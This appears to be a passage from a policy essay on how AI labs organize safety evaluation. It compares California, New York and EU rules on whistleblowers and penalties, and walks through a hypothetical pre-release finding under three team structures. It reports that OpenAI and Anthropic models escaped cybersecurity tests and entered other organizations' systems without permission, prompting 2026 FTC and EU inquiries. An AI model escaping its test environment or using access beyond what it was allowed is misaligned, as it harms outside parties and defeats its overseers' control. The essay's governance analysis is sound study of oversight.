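| Risks from internal use | Developers assess them throughout the model's life | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
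| Whistleblowers | Lists not retaliating as a sign of a healthy risk culture | Protects safety staff and requires an anonymous channel | No specific protection |
| Maximum state penalty for breaking the company's own framework | None in the code itself | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Protection for staff who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, including embedded evaluators. The company can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to their manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

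If a company dismisses an employee who made a report, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This protects her better than the EU's minimum protection for data protection officers would, because companies can easily present a dismissal as part of a reorganization. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

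Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. An ordinary engineer who discovers a danger also lacks these protections, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of legal violations.

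New York's final law has no whistleblower section, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers also dropped a requirement for outside audits. The EU code mentions bad appraisals only in a list of examples of retaliation. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter thought existing legal protections were limited, and urged the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel.

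### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside punishment is potentially the most powerful of the five conditions because it can make executives want what their safety staff want. Regulators began to test it on frontier labs in the fall of 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models escaped from cybersecurity tests and entered other organizations' systems without permission, as Yicai reported in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

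*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the American investigation of the two companies on September 30. In mid-October the FTC demanded documents from both, according to the Axios report *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a summary of Axios's reporting, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The FTC also planned to make top executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

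The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information that same month, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The European Commission had gained its enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models and ordering recalls, only in August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By December 6 it was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

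The possible EU fines, up to 3% of yearly sales, are large enough to influence executives. A lab with sales of $50 billion would risk $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The regulators also acted within months of the companies' disclosures, but neither inquiry had led to a penalty by early December. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, before either inquiry became public, so the inquiries probably don't explain that decision.

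It is also unclear whether the EU can punish what happens inside a lab. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about the AI Act's reach, and some argued that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU could punish a dangerous release but perhaps not a dangerous test. The FTC's investigation concerns consumer protection, which may not suit a case where the victims are other companies.

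Still, the inquiries could produce some of the evidence missing from most accounts of safety teams. If the documents include dated warnings from safety staff and executives' replies, they could show who won a dispute and when, as the sworn testimony about Twitter did.

### A dangerous capability two weeks before release

Suppose that two weeks before a model's release, an embedded evaluator runs a longer test than usual and finds that the model can break into a well-defended company network without help. She needs five days to confirm the result, and building a safeguard would take another 20, so the release would be 11 days late. The company could instead release the model on time to a small group of vetted customers.

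In an embedded-only structure, she tells the research manager that day. If he takes the finding seriously, this structure is the fastest, because the team can start work on the safeguard without asking anyone. But his bonus depends on the release date. He asks her to repeat the test at its usual length, the model fails to break in, and he describes her original result as an unusual case. Nobody above him learns that she disagreed. She could use the anonymous channel that California requires, but the directors might not see her report for three months. The law would also protect her if she went to the attorney general, though few people would do that over a test result they had only just confirmed.

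If the lab has only a central office, no evaluator works inside the research team, so nobody runs the longer test that day. The office receives the finished model a week before release. If its staff think to run the longer test, confirming the result takes five days, which leaves two before the release. They can refuse approval, but adding the safeguard would now make the release 18 days late, and executives will press harder for an exception. Employees have also spent another week using the model internally without restrictions.

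Under dual reporting, the embedded evaluator tells the research manager and the central office on the same day. The office immediately restricts internal use and sends a second evaluator to help confirm the result. The manager objects that the longer test is unrealistic. Because he could be right, the head of safety sends both arguments in writing to the chief executive for a decision and copies the board's safety committee. The company can then start work on the safeguard or prepare a limited release with more than a week to spare.

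This takes more staff time, and a false alarm would annoy everyone involved. The research team may also be slower to show the evaluator its next experimental model, unless the central office helped to solve the problem as well as reporting it. The chief executive could still release the model to everyone on the original date, much as Musk went ahead with Twitter Blue, but the board would know about the evaluator's warning before the release, in time to step in.
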